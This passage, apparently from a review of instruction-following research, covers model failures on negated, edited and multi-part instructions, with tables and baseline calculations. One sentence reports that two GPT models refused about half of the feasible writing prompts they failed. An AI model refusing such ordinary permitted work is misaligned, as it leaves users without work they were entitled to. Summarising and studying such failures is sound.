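Other features of the test could make the models look less responsive than they were. Some edited problems may have had the same answers as the originals, in which case passing the old tests was correct. The 54% also combines results from prompts with one to ten edits, so it is not the rate after a single changed word. After ten edits, most of the models without extended reasoning passed less than 30% of the time. Ismailov and Asanova also mention changes of unit, but report no separate result for them.

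The function name matters because the prompt includes starter code that the model has to complete. For example, the name `max_profit` identifies a well-known problem with many published solutions, and it still points to them when the description is changed to ask for the minimum. Replacing the name with the neutral word "solved" lowered the share of solutions that passed the old tests from 46% to 34%.

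The deletions show how much information the function name carries, because models that were given the name usually solved the original problem even after most of the description was removed. (Ismailov and Asanova report removing 90% of the words, but the procedure they describe elsewhere, removing a tenth of the remaining words ten times, would remove only 65%.) However, a prompt that asks for the minimum in a function named for the maximum is contradictory, and a programmer might also conclude that the changed word was the mistake.

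Extended reasoning did not help here. After a flip, the reasoning models passed the old tests 1.6 points more often than the others did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Asking for a wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used edits that leave less doubt about what the user wants. They gave Qwen3.5 models a normal instruction and then a conflicting one, which told them to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. One version changed only the word "correctly" to "incorrectly".

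A model that cannot solve a problem will often give a wrong answer whatever the instruction is, and could seem obedient by accident. The instruction-following failure rate therefore counts only items that the model gets right under the normal instruction:

failure rate = (items right under the normal instruction and given the same right answer under the new one) / (items right under the normal instruction)

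If a model normally solves 80 of 100 questions and still gives the right answer to 20 of those 80 when told to give a wrong one, its failure rate is 25%. These are the rates in percent, averaged over three wordings of each instruction:

| Model size | ARC-Challenge: wrong option | Rotten Tomatoes: opposite sentiment | MAWPS: double the answer | MultiArith: double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
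| 0.8 billion | 79.75 | 93.57 | 60.83 | 60.69 |
| 2 billion | 92.06 | 84.14 | 24.21 | 21.51 |
| 4 billion | 36.06 | 36.83 | 25.23 | 19.91 |
| 9 billion | 20.06 | 49.92 | 4.19 | 5.19 |
| 27 billion | 0.53 | 8.63 | 5.61 | 17.73 |

Random guessing would give a failure rate of 25% with four options and 50% with two sentiments. The largest model failed far less often than this, while the smallest models failed far more often, so they were systematically giving the answer they had been told to avoid.

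The arithmetic rates need more careful interpretation because any number except the original answer counts as a success, even if it is not double that answer. The 2-billion-parameter model's 21.51% on MultiArith is also based on only about 11 solved problems per wording. The rise between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models is based on more data, with 7 failures in 141 solved problems for the smaller model and about 31 in 175 for the larger. However, the 27-billion-parameter model's rate varied between wordings, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and did not show a similar rise on the other two arithmetic datasets.

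Wording mattered most for models of intermediate size. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. The model must have followed at least one wording nearly all the time and failed to follow another most of the time, so a test with a single wording could have made its failure rate look very low or very high.

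All of these models ran with thinking switched off, which may have made it harder to find the usual answer and then change it. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that conflict with training habits, also has a category for deliberately incorrect answers. On the English questions, o3-mini scored 93.9%, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort 75.3%, GPT-4.1 30.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1 zero. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 58.4%, compared with 21.9% for the version without thinking. But in the question correction category, the thinking version scored 5.9% and the other 34.8%. Reasoning therefore seems to help with some unusual instructions and not others.

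### Negation and exceptions in 2026 models

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the newest large test, turned ordinary questions into negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is correct. On questions that each model had answered correctly before negation, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time. The six open models ranged from 37% for Gemma 3-27B to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B.

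These rates are surprisingly high for recent commercial models, but the questions are odd. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and someone reading the question might assume that "not" was a typing error. Yoon and colleagues did not test people on the questions, so there is no human rate for comparison. They also negated single questions rather than task descriptions. Models may do much better on a normal request such as "List the campgrounds that do not allow dogs".

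There is much less evidence on exceptions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), a problem about light from a sodium lamp explicitly excluded one wavelength. GPT-5.6-Sol used the excluded wavelength in all four attempts, although its working was otherwise right. This is a single problem from a list of those the model persistently got wrong, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

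*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from programming agents, which had to follow rules on things such as code style and tool use. An agent may comply with a rule only because it would have done the same thing anyway. To identify such cases, the researchers reran tasks without the rule and observed what models did by default. Where they lacked this evidence, they used judgement to label whether the rule matched default behaviour.

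All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed the defaults. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of all rules but 78.6% of these, and GPT-5.5 followed 83.1% of all rules but 77.0% of these. The gap between these rules and the rest is larger, because the overall figures include these rules, which make up about half of the total. If that share holds for each model, Claude Opus 4.7 followed about 94% of the remaining rules and GPT-5.5 about 90%. Rules that oppose the defaults may also be harder to carry out, which could account for part of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

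### Misunderstanding, habit or a guess about the user

A model that gives the old answer after an edit may have misinterpreted the new wording, detected the change but defaulted to the familiar answer, or treated the edit as a mistake by the user. The last possibility also arose with swapped label definitions, which a careful human coder might have taken for an error in the codebook.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to separate misunderstanding from the other two. They changed a condition in known mathematics problems so that the answer was different, and had a language model check whether the early part of each solution took account of the change. They then calculated accuracy only for the solutions that did.

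On 34 altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B noted the conditions in 82% of attempts, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not reason at length. In the attempts that noted the conditions, QwQ-32B was right 49% of the time and Qwen2.5 59%. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about seven points, but 50 problems from another dataset gave a similar gap. Misunderstanding therefore cannot explain most of the errors. Some of the other errors may be ordinary mistakes on difficult problems rather than a return to the original problem's solution.

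The written reasoning sometimes includes a guess about what the user meant. One puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs), but a reasoning model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. In another puzzle, about breeding rabbits, a model changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile", which restored the familiar problem.

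For negation, Yoon and colleagues examined attention heads in Gemma 3-12B, the components that control how much the model draws on each earlier token. One head helps to retrieve the usual answer by attending to the words that identify it, such as "Spain". When the model answered a negated question successfully, negation had reduced the share of the head's attention on those words from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated the old answer, the share had fallen only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The word "not" therefore affected the computation in both cases, but too weakly in the second to change the answer. This supports the explanation that the model repeats the old answer out of habit rather than because it misunderstands the question, at least for Gemma 3-12B.

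They then trained the model to make a larger correction. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score, or logit. If *z* is a token's score for the normal question and *z*′ its score for the negated one, the training target is

*z* + β(*z*′ − *z*)

where β is at least 1. Suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 for the normal question, and negation changes these to 8 and 7. Madrid still wins. With β = 2, the changes double and the targets become 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris. The method picks the smallest β that puts another token far enough ahead, and it requires a larger lead when the model was more confident in its original answer.

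After this training, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer to 96.6% of negated questions from the training dataset, up from 58.1%, and to 85.0% of those from five other datasets, up from 46.9%. Its average on four general benchmarks barely changed, from 78.0 to 77.7. The model learned to act on "not" more reliably, but it may also have become less likely to question a "not" that is a mistake.

Separating all three explanations would take an experiment that varies the prompt in several ways. The model could first restate the task, the prompt could confirm that the unusual wording is deliberate, and the researchers could replace a familiar problem with an invented one. The explanations predict different results:

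| Explanation | Restates the edited task correctly | Confirming the wording helps | An invented problem helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | No | Little | Little |
| Habit | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Guess about the user | Yes | Yes | Yes, since less suggests a mistake |

Comparing answers with and without confirmation that the wording is intentional would show whether a model ignores the edit out of habit or because it guesses the edit is a mistake. This comparison would need a control, because a sentence such as "The word 'ban' is intentional" also draws attention to the word. A second prompt could stress the word without confirming it, for instance by printing it in capitals.

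None of these studies made all of these comparisons, but some of the results narrow the possible explanations. Farajidizaji and Raina's instructions included "Do not select that option. Instead, select an incorrect option", which could hardly be a typing error, so the smallest models probably did not fail because they guessed that the user had made a mistake. The coding edits leave the question open because Ismailov and Asanova required every answer to be a program, so a model that suspected a mistake could not ask which problem the user wanted solved.

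## Can models combine tasks that they can do separately?

Many requests join several tasks, as ZEST's merged questions did, and a model that can do each task alone may still get the whole request wrong. Combining the tasks may not be what caused the failure, since errors on the separate tasks also add up.

### Four ways to combine tasks

The camper's requests could combine tasks in four ways:

| Kind of combination | Example | How the parts are connected |
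|---|---|---|
| Tasks joined by "and" or "or" | List the campgrounds that allow dogs and have showers | Separate judgements decide each answer |
| Steps that feed one another | Delete the phone numbers from each notice, then discard any notice under 200 characters | Each step works on the result of the one before |
| Several requirements on one output | Summarise the notice in three sentences, without digits, and mention the campground's name | One text has to meet every requirement |
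| Unrelated tasks in one prompt | Answer these ten questions about ten parks | The tasks share only the prompt |

When one step uses the output of another, their order can change the result. A 210-character notice that includes a 12-character phone number passes the minimum length check if the check comes before the number is deleted, but fails if it comes after.

### How often should the whole succeed?

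If *n* parts succeed independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

*P*(all succeed) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

Ten parts at 95% each will all succeed 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time. A model that completes 60% of such requests has shown no difficulty with combining tasks. Evidence of a composition failure has to be a result below this baseline:

| Success on each part | 2 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts |
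|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

This formula assumes that every part has to be right, which isn't always true when "and" or "or" joins two conditions. Suppose a model judges dogs and showers correctly 95% of the time each, and the request is for campgrounds with both. For a campground that has both, both judgements must be right, which happens 90% of the time. For a campground that has neither, the answer is wrong only if both judgements are, so the model is right 99.75% of the time. With "or", these two figures swap. A test of "and" or "or" must therefore account for how many items meet each condition. None of the studies below tests "or".

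### Several judgements about one text

*CDR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of instructions for cleaning text, is mainly about steps whose order matters. It also includes a smaller test in which models made several judgements about a text, either one at a time or together in one JSON record. In one task, they scored an answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In another, they labelled a user's prompt and a model's response as safe or unsafe and named the kinds of risk involved.

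The benchmark's published rates for single judgements make it possible to calculate the baseline:

| Task | Model | Single judgements right | All right, if independent | All right in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five quality scores | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33–64% | 2.9% | 7.7% |
| Five quality scores | Qwen3.6-27B | 52–74% | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| Three safety labels | Claude Opus 4.7 | 58–89% | 43.4% | 48.0% |
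| Three safety labels | GPT-5.5 | 55–87% | 35.4% | 46.0% |

The benchmark instead compares complete records with the average single judgement. On the quality scores, Claude Opus 4.7 drops 43.6 points and Qwen3.6-27B drops 58.7. Most of each drop occurs because five uncertain judgements all have to be right. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the baseline on quality scores, and both models in the table did better than it on safety labels, probably because a text that makes one label obvious often makes the others easier too.

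Qwen3.6-27B produced about 11 complete records out of 300, below the baseline of 27. The scoring may explain part of this gap. A request counted as solved if the model succeeded with any of three wordings. The five single judgements could therefore each succeed with a different wording, but a complete record required the model to get all five right with the same wording.

### Up to twelve requirements on one output

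*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with 1 to 12 requirements each. The requirements were of 36 types, such as an exact number of sentences, a forbidden letter or a table of a given size. A typical prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy that has three paragraphs, avoids the letter "e" and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs checked every requirement, and a filter removed combinations that were impossible to meet.

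| Requirements in the prompt | Average success on each | All met | All met, by Vasileva's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 69.0% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The paper calls this decline a phase transition, which would mean that success stays fairly steady up to some number of requirements and then collapses. The fitted curve has no such point. For *k* requirements it is

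*P*(all met) = *e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.003

Each added requirement reduces the average success rate across 15 models by about 31% of its previous value. The second requirement causes the largest drop in percentage points, from 69% to 47%. The average could hide sharp drops at different points for different models, but success on individual requirements also declined fairly steadily for most models. GPT-5.5's rate, for example, fell from 98.4% with one requirement to 90.4% with five and 80.2% with eight. The reported limit of five or six requirements is based on a 50% success threshold. GPT-5.5 fell below that threshold at seven requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 at six, and 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer.

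GPT-5.5's results do show that combining requirements hurts performance. If it met each of seven requirements 98.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all seven 89% of the time, but it did so less than half of the time. Vasileva attributes the decline to accumulating errors rather than interference, because failing one requirement in a prompt hardly predicted failing another (the average correlation was 0.07). However, the success rate for each requirement fell as the list grew, so the requirements did make one another harder to meet, even if no particular pairs conflicted.

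Part of the decline may come from the set-up. All the models except Claude Opus 4.7 had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, and reasoning can use many of them. Raising the limit to 16,384 moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth place to second. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below 50% at five requirements instead of three. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro also refused about half of the possible prompts that they failed, and a refusal usually breaks several requirements.

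With each requirement added to the prompt, models' success rate on structural requirements, such as the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, fell by about 7.3% of its original value, compared with 3.6% for requirements on particular letters and words. Models met an exact sentence count 100% of the time when it was the only requirement, but 54% of the time across prompts of all lengths. They avoided a given word 98% of the time when that was the only requirement, and 90% of the time across prompts of all lengths.

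Success at producing a required JSON structure fell from 93% when it was the only requirement to 68% overall, although Vasileva describes it as immune to the effect. The decline was slower than for most requirements. Vasileva proposes that requirements fail fastest when a model has to keep track of them throughout the text. Avoiding a letter is one of the paper's examples, but it was also one of only three requirements that kept over 80% of their original success rate in prompts with eight or more requirements.

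Asking models to plan first did not help. Models could handle one or two more requirements when they either checked and revised their answer or made five attempts. Five attempts helped only about two-fifths as much as they would have if the attempts had been independent, because models tended to fail the same prompts each time.

These requirements are artificial, but realistic ones can be difficult even separately. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 334 university-level science problems with requirements such as stating assumptions or checking units. GPT-5.2 stated its assumptions in 65.3% of the cases that required it, used units as required in 38.3%, and checked whether its method applied in 32.7%. If success on each requirement were independent, it would meet all three on the same problem only about 8% of the time. Two judge models had to find explicit evidence of compliance,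 so a correct solution could still fail.

### Unrelated questions in one prompt

Unrelated questions test the effect of combining tasks more directly, because each question stays the same and only the rest of the prompt changes. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked alone. They put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these in one prompt and scored each question separately. If the questions did not affect one another, accuracy on each would stay the same however many were in the prompt.

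Claude Opus 5's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's science questions fell by about 7 percentage points when a prompt contained ten of them. Li and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three of its screening attempts, but a question that it answers correctly 90% of the time passes this screen 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If they had assumed a starting accuracy of 100%, such questions would have seemed to lose 10 points even if combining them had no effect. They instead measured the loss relative to separate runs of each question alone, so the screen does not explain the 7-point drop.

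The screen does limit what the 7 points describe, because it removed the questions that Claude Opus 5 often got wrong. On nearly the full set, with six questions per prompt, the loss was much smaller:

| Model | Accuracy, one question per prompt | Accuracy, six per prompt | Reduction in output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 66.7% | 56.4% | 67.8% |
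| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 53.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | 18.2% |

Using groups of six questions rather than ten may explain part of the difference. The full set also includes questions that Claude Opus 5 usually missed when they were asked alone, so changing the prompt could raise accuracy on them as well as lower it. The loss of 0.9 points is the better guide for people who send ordinary mixed questions in small groups.

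### Does each question get too little thinking?

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to an implicit thinking budget. When questions share a prompt, the model writes less reasoning for each, and some questions no longer get enough. To measure this in open-weight models, the researchers gave every question a tag such as "Q01" and told the model to name the tag whenever it turned to that question. They could then count the tokens of reasoning, *T*(*k*), that a question received in a prompt with *k* questions. The ratio to its length alone roughly followed a power law:

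*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) ≈ *kᵐ*

The median *m* was −0.54, so with ten questions, each one gets about 10^−0.54 = 29% of its usual reasoning. A question that normally takes 1,000 tokens would get about 290, and one that normally takes 8,000 would get about 2,300. If the model needs 200 tokens to answer the first correctly and 5,000 to answer the second, it can still answer the first but will probably get the second wrong.

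Several results fit this explanation. Accuracy fell most on questions that models answered with long reasoning when asked alone, although these questions did not consistently lose a larger share of their tokens. On two datasets that need little reasoning, accuracy often rose, and it fell only where one model broke the answer format. Fewer than 1% of responses reached the context limit on most datasets, so the limit did not cause the losses.

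Questions with long reasoning may simply be harder, and accuracy on them could fall for other reasons. To check this, Li and colleagues gave the models one question at a time and cut off the reasoning at the length it had reached in a shared prompt. Accuracy again fell most on questions with long reasoning. This supports a causal role for length, but cutting off the reasoning lowered accuracy more than sharing a prompt did, so the two are not equivalent.

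The amount of reasoning does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. Qwen3 4B Thinking and Qwen3 8B shortened their output by almost the same proportion, but the 4B model lost about twice as much accuracy. Three training stages of OLMo 3 7B, a model with published training data, shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, yet the stage trained by reinforcement learning lost substantially less accuracy than the two before it. The evidence for the explanation is weaker for Claude Opus 5, because only total output lengths are available, not the amount of reasoning on each question.

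The explanation still has a practical use. Li and colleagues measured which questions lost accuracy when asked alongside others, asked those alone or in small groups, and grouped the rest more freely. On GPQA-Diamond, this reduced Claude Opus 5's output by 24% and its accuracy by only 0.4 points. The reduction in output depends on testing the questions in advance. When a simple program predicted which questions were sensitive, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by 2 points and its output hardly fell.

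### Steps whose order matters

The main part of *CDR-Bench* gives a model a text and a series of cleaning steps. Some steps are edits, such as deleting email addresses, and others are filters, such as rejecting a text that is too short. The model must return the edited text and a decision to keep or drop it. A program carries out the same steps to produce the correct result, which the model must match exactly, apart from blank lines and leading or trailing spaces. Each request comes in three wordings, and success with any one of them counts.

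| What the model had to do | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One edit | 30.3% | 29.6% |
| Several edits in a fixed order | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Several edits whose order changes the result | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| The same edits, correct in both orders | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| One filter | 88.1% | 73.8% |
| A filter before the edits | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| A filter between the edits | 25.0% | 33.2% |
| A filter after the edits | 15.0% | 24.0% |

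The drop in success from one edit to several is no evidence that the model fails to combine edits. If two edits each succeeded 30.3% of the time independently, both would succeed only 9% of the time, and GPT-5.4 managed 22.7%. The average for single edits probably includes some very hard edits that are less common in the longer requests. The model also rarely gets both orders right, mainly because each order rarely works on its own. Two independent attempts at 14.0% each would both succeed 2% of the time, and the test result was 4.9%.

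Moving a filter has a large effect partly because it changes how much work the model has to do. If the filter comes first and rejects the text, the right answer is the original text unchanged. If it comes last, the model has to complete every edit correctly, whether it keeps the text or not. The benchmark sets its filters to reject about half of the texts. Combining GPT-5.4's separate success rates on filters and multiple edits gives a rough prediction of 54% accuracy with the filter first and 20% with it last. The predicted gap accounts for about 34 of the 47 points between the two positions, and the model's difficulty with judging its own edited text could explain some of the rest.

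The wrong answers provide better evidence of a problem with order. When the instructions swapped the order of two edits, 59.4% of the wrong outputs from three models were closer to the result of the original order, and 38.6% were closer to the result of the requested order. The models may have reverted to a more familiar order. But incomplete edits could produce the same pattern if the result of the original order happened to be closer to the starting text.

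These results come from models with reasoning switched off where possible, because people often clean data in bulk and need a fast, cheap method. Switching reasoning on raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate by 19.6 points on the filter tasks and by less on reordered edits. Asking the model to describe the intermediate versions of the text also raised the share of filter tasks it got right in all three positions, from 3.7% to 12.3%.

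### Do models match familiar patterns instead of composing?

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives an older explanation for composition failures. As Li and colleagues summarise it, models match solution patterns from their training data instead of learning a systematic procedure. A model might therefore solve a familiar chain of steps but fail on an unfamiliar one made of equally easy steps.

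According to Vasileva, Dziri and colleagues found that success fell exponentially as the chain of steps got longer. That result alone cannot establish that the models were pattern matching, because independent errors at each step would produce the same kind of decline. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 60% of ten-step chains and 36% of twenty-step chains, even if it follows the right procedure throughout.

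The swapped edits in *CDR-Bench* are closer to a test of pattern matching, since only the order of the steps changes. Models' tendency towards the original order is consistent with pattern matching. Unrelated questions cannot test for it, because no answer depends on another.

Distraction may also make it harder for models to combine tasks. Vasileva describes work by Lv and colleagues (2026) in which performance fell from 60% to 48% as the number of subtasks grew. They found that the models were spreading their attention over parts of the request that were irrelevant at that moment. Directing attention to the relevant part recovered 6 to 10 points without retraining. That improvement does not obviously follow from the pattern-matching or thinking-budget explanations.

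Newer reasoning models have weakened the case that models are generally unable to combine tasks. They can write out intermediate results, which helped most in *CDR-Bench* when a later decision depended on an earlier edit. Claude Opus 5 lost less than a point on the broad set of questions when six shared a prompt. But reasoning has also created a new way to fail. A model that can solve a hard problem with enough thinking may stop too early when the prompt contains other tasks. To distinguish this from pattern matching, researchers could give a reasoning model familiar and unfamiliar chains of the same steps, with the same amount of thinking for each. If the model still failed more often on the unfamiliar chains, a shortage of thinking could not explain the difference.
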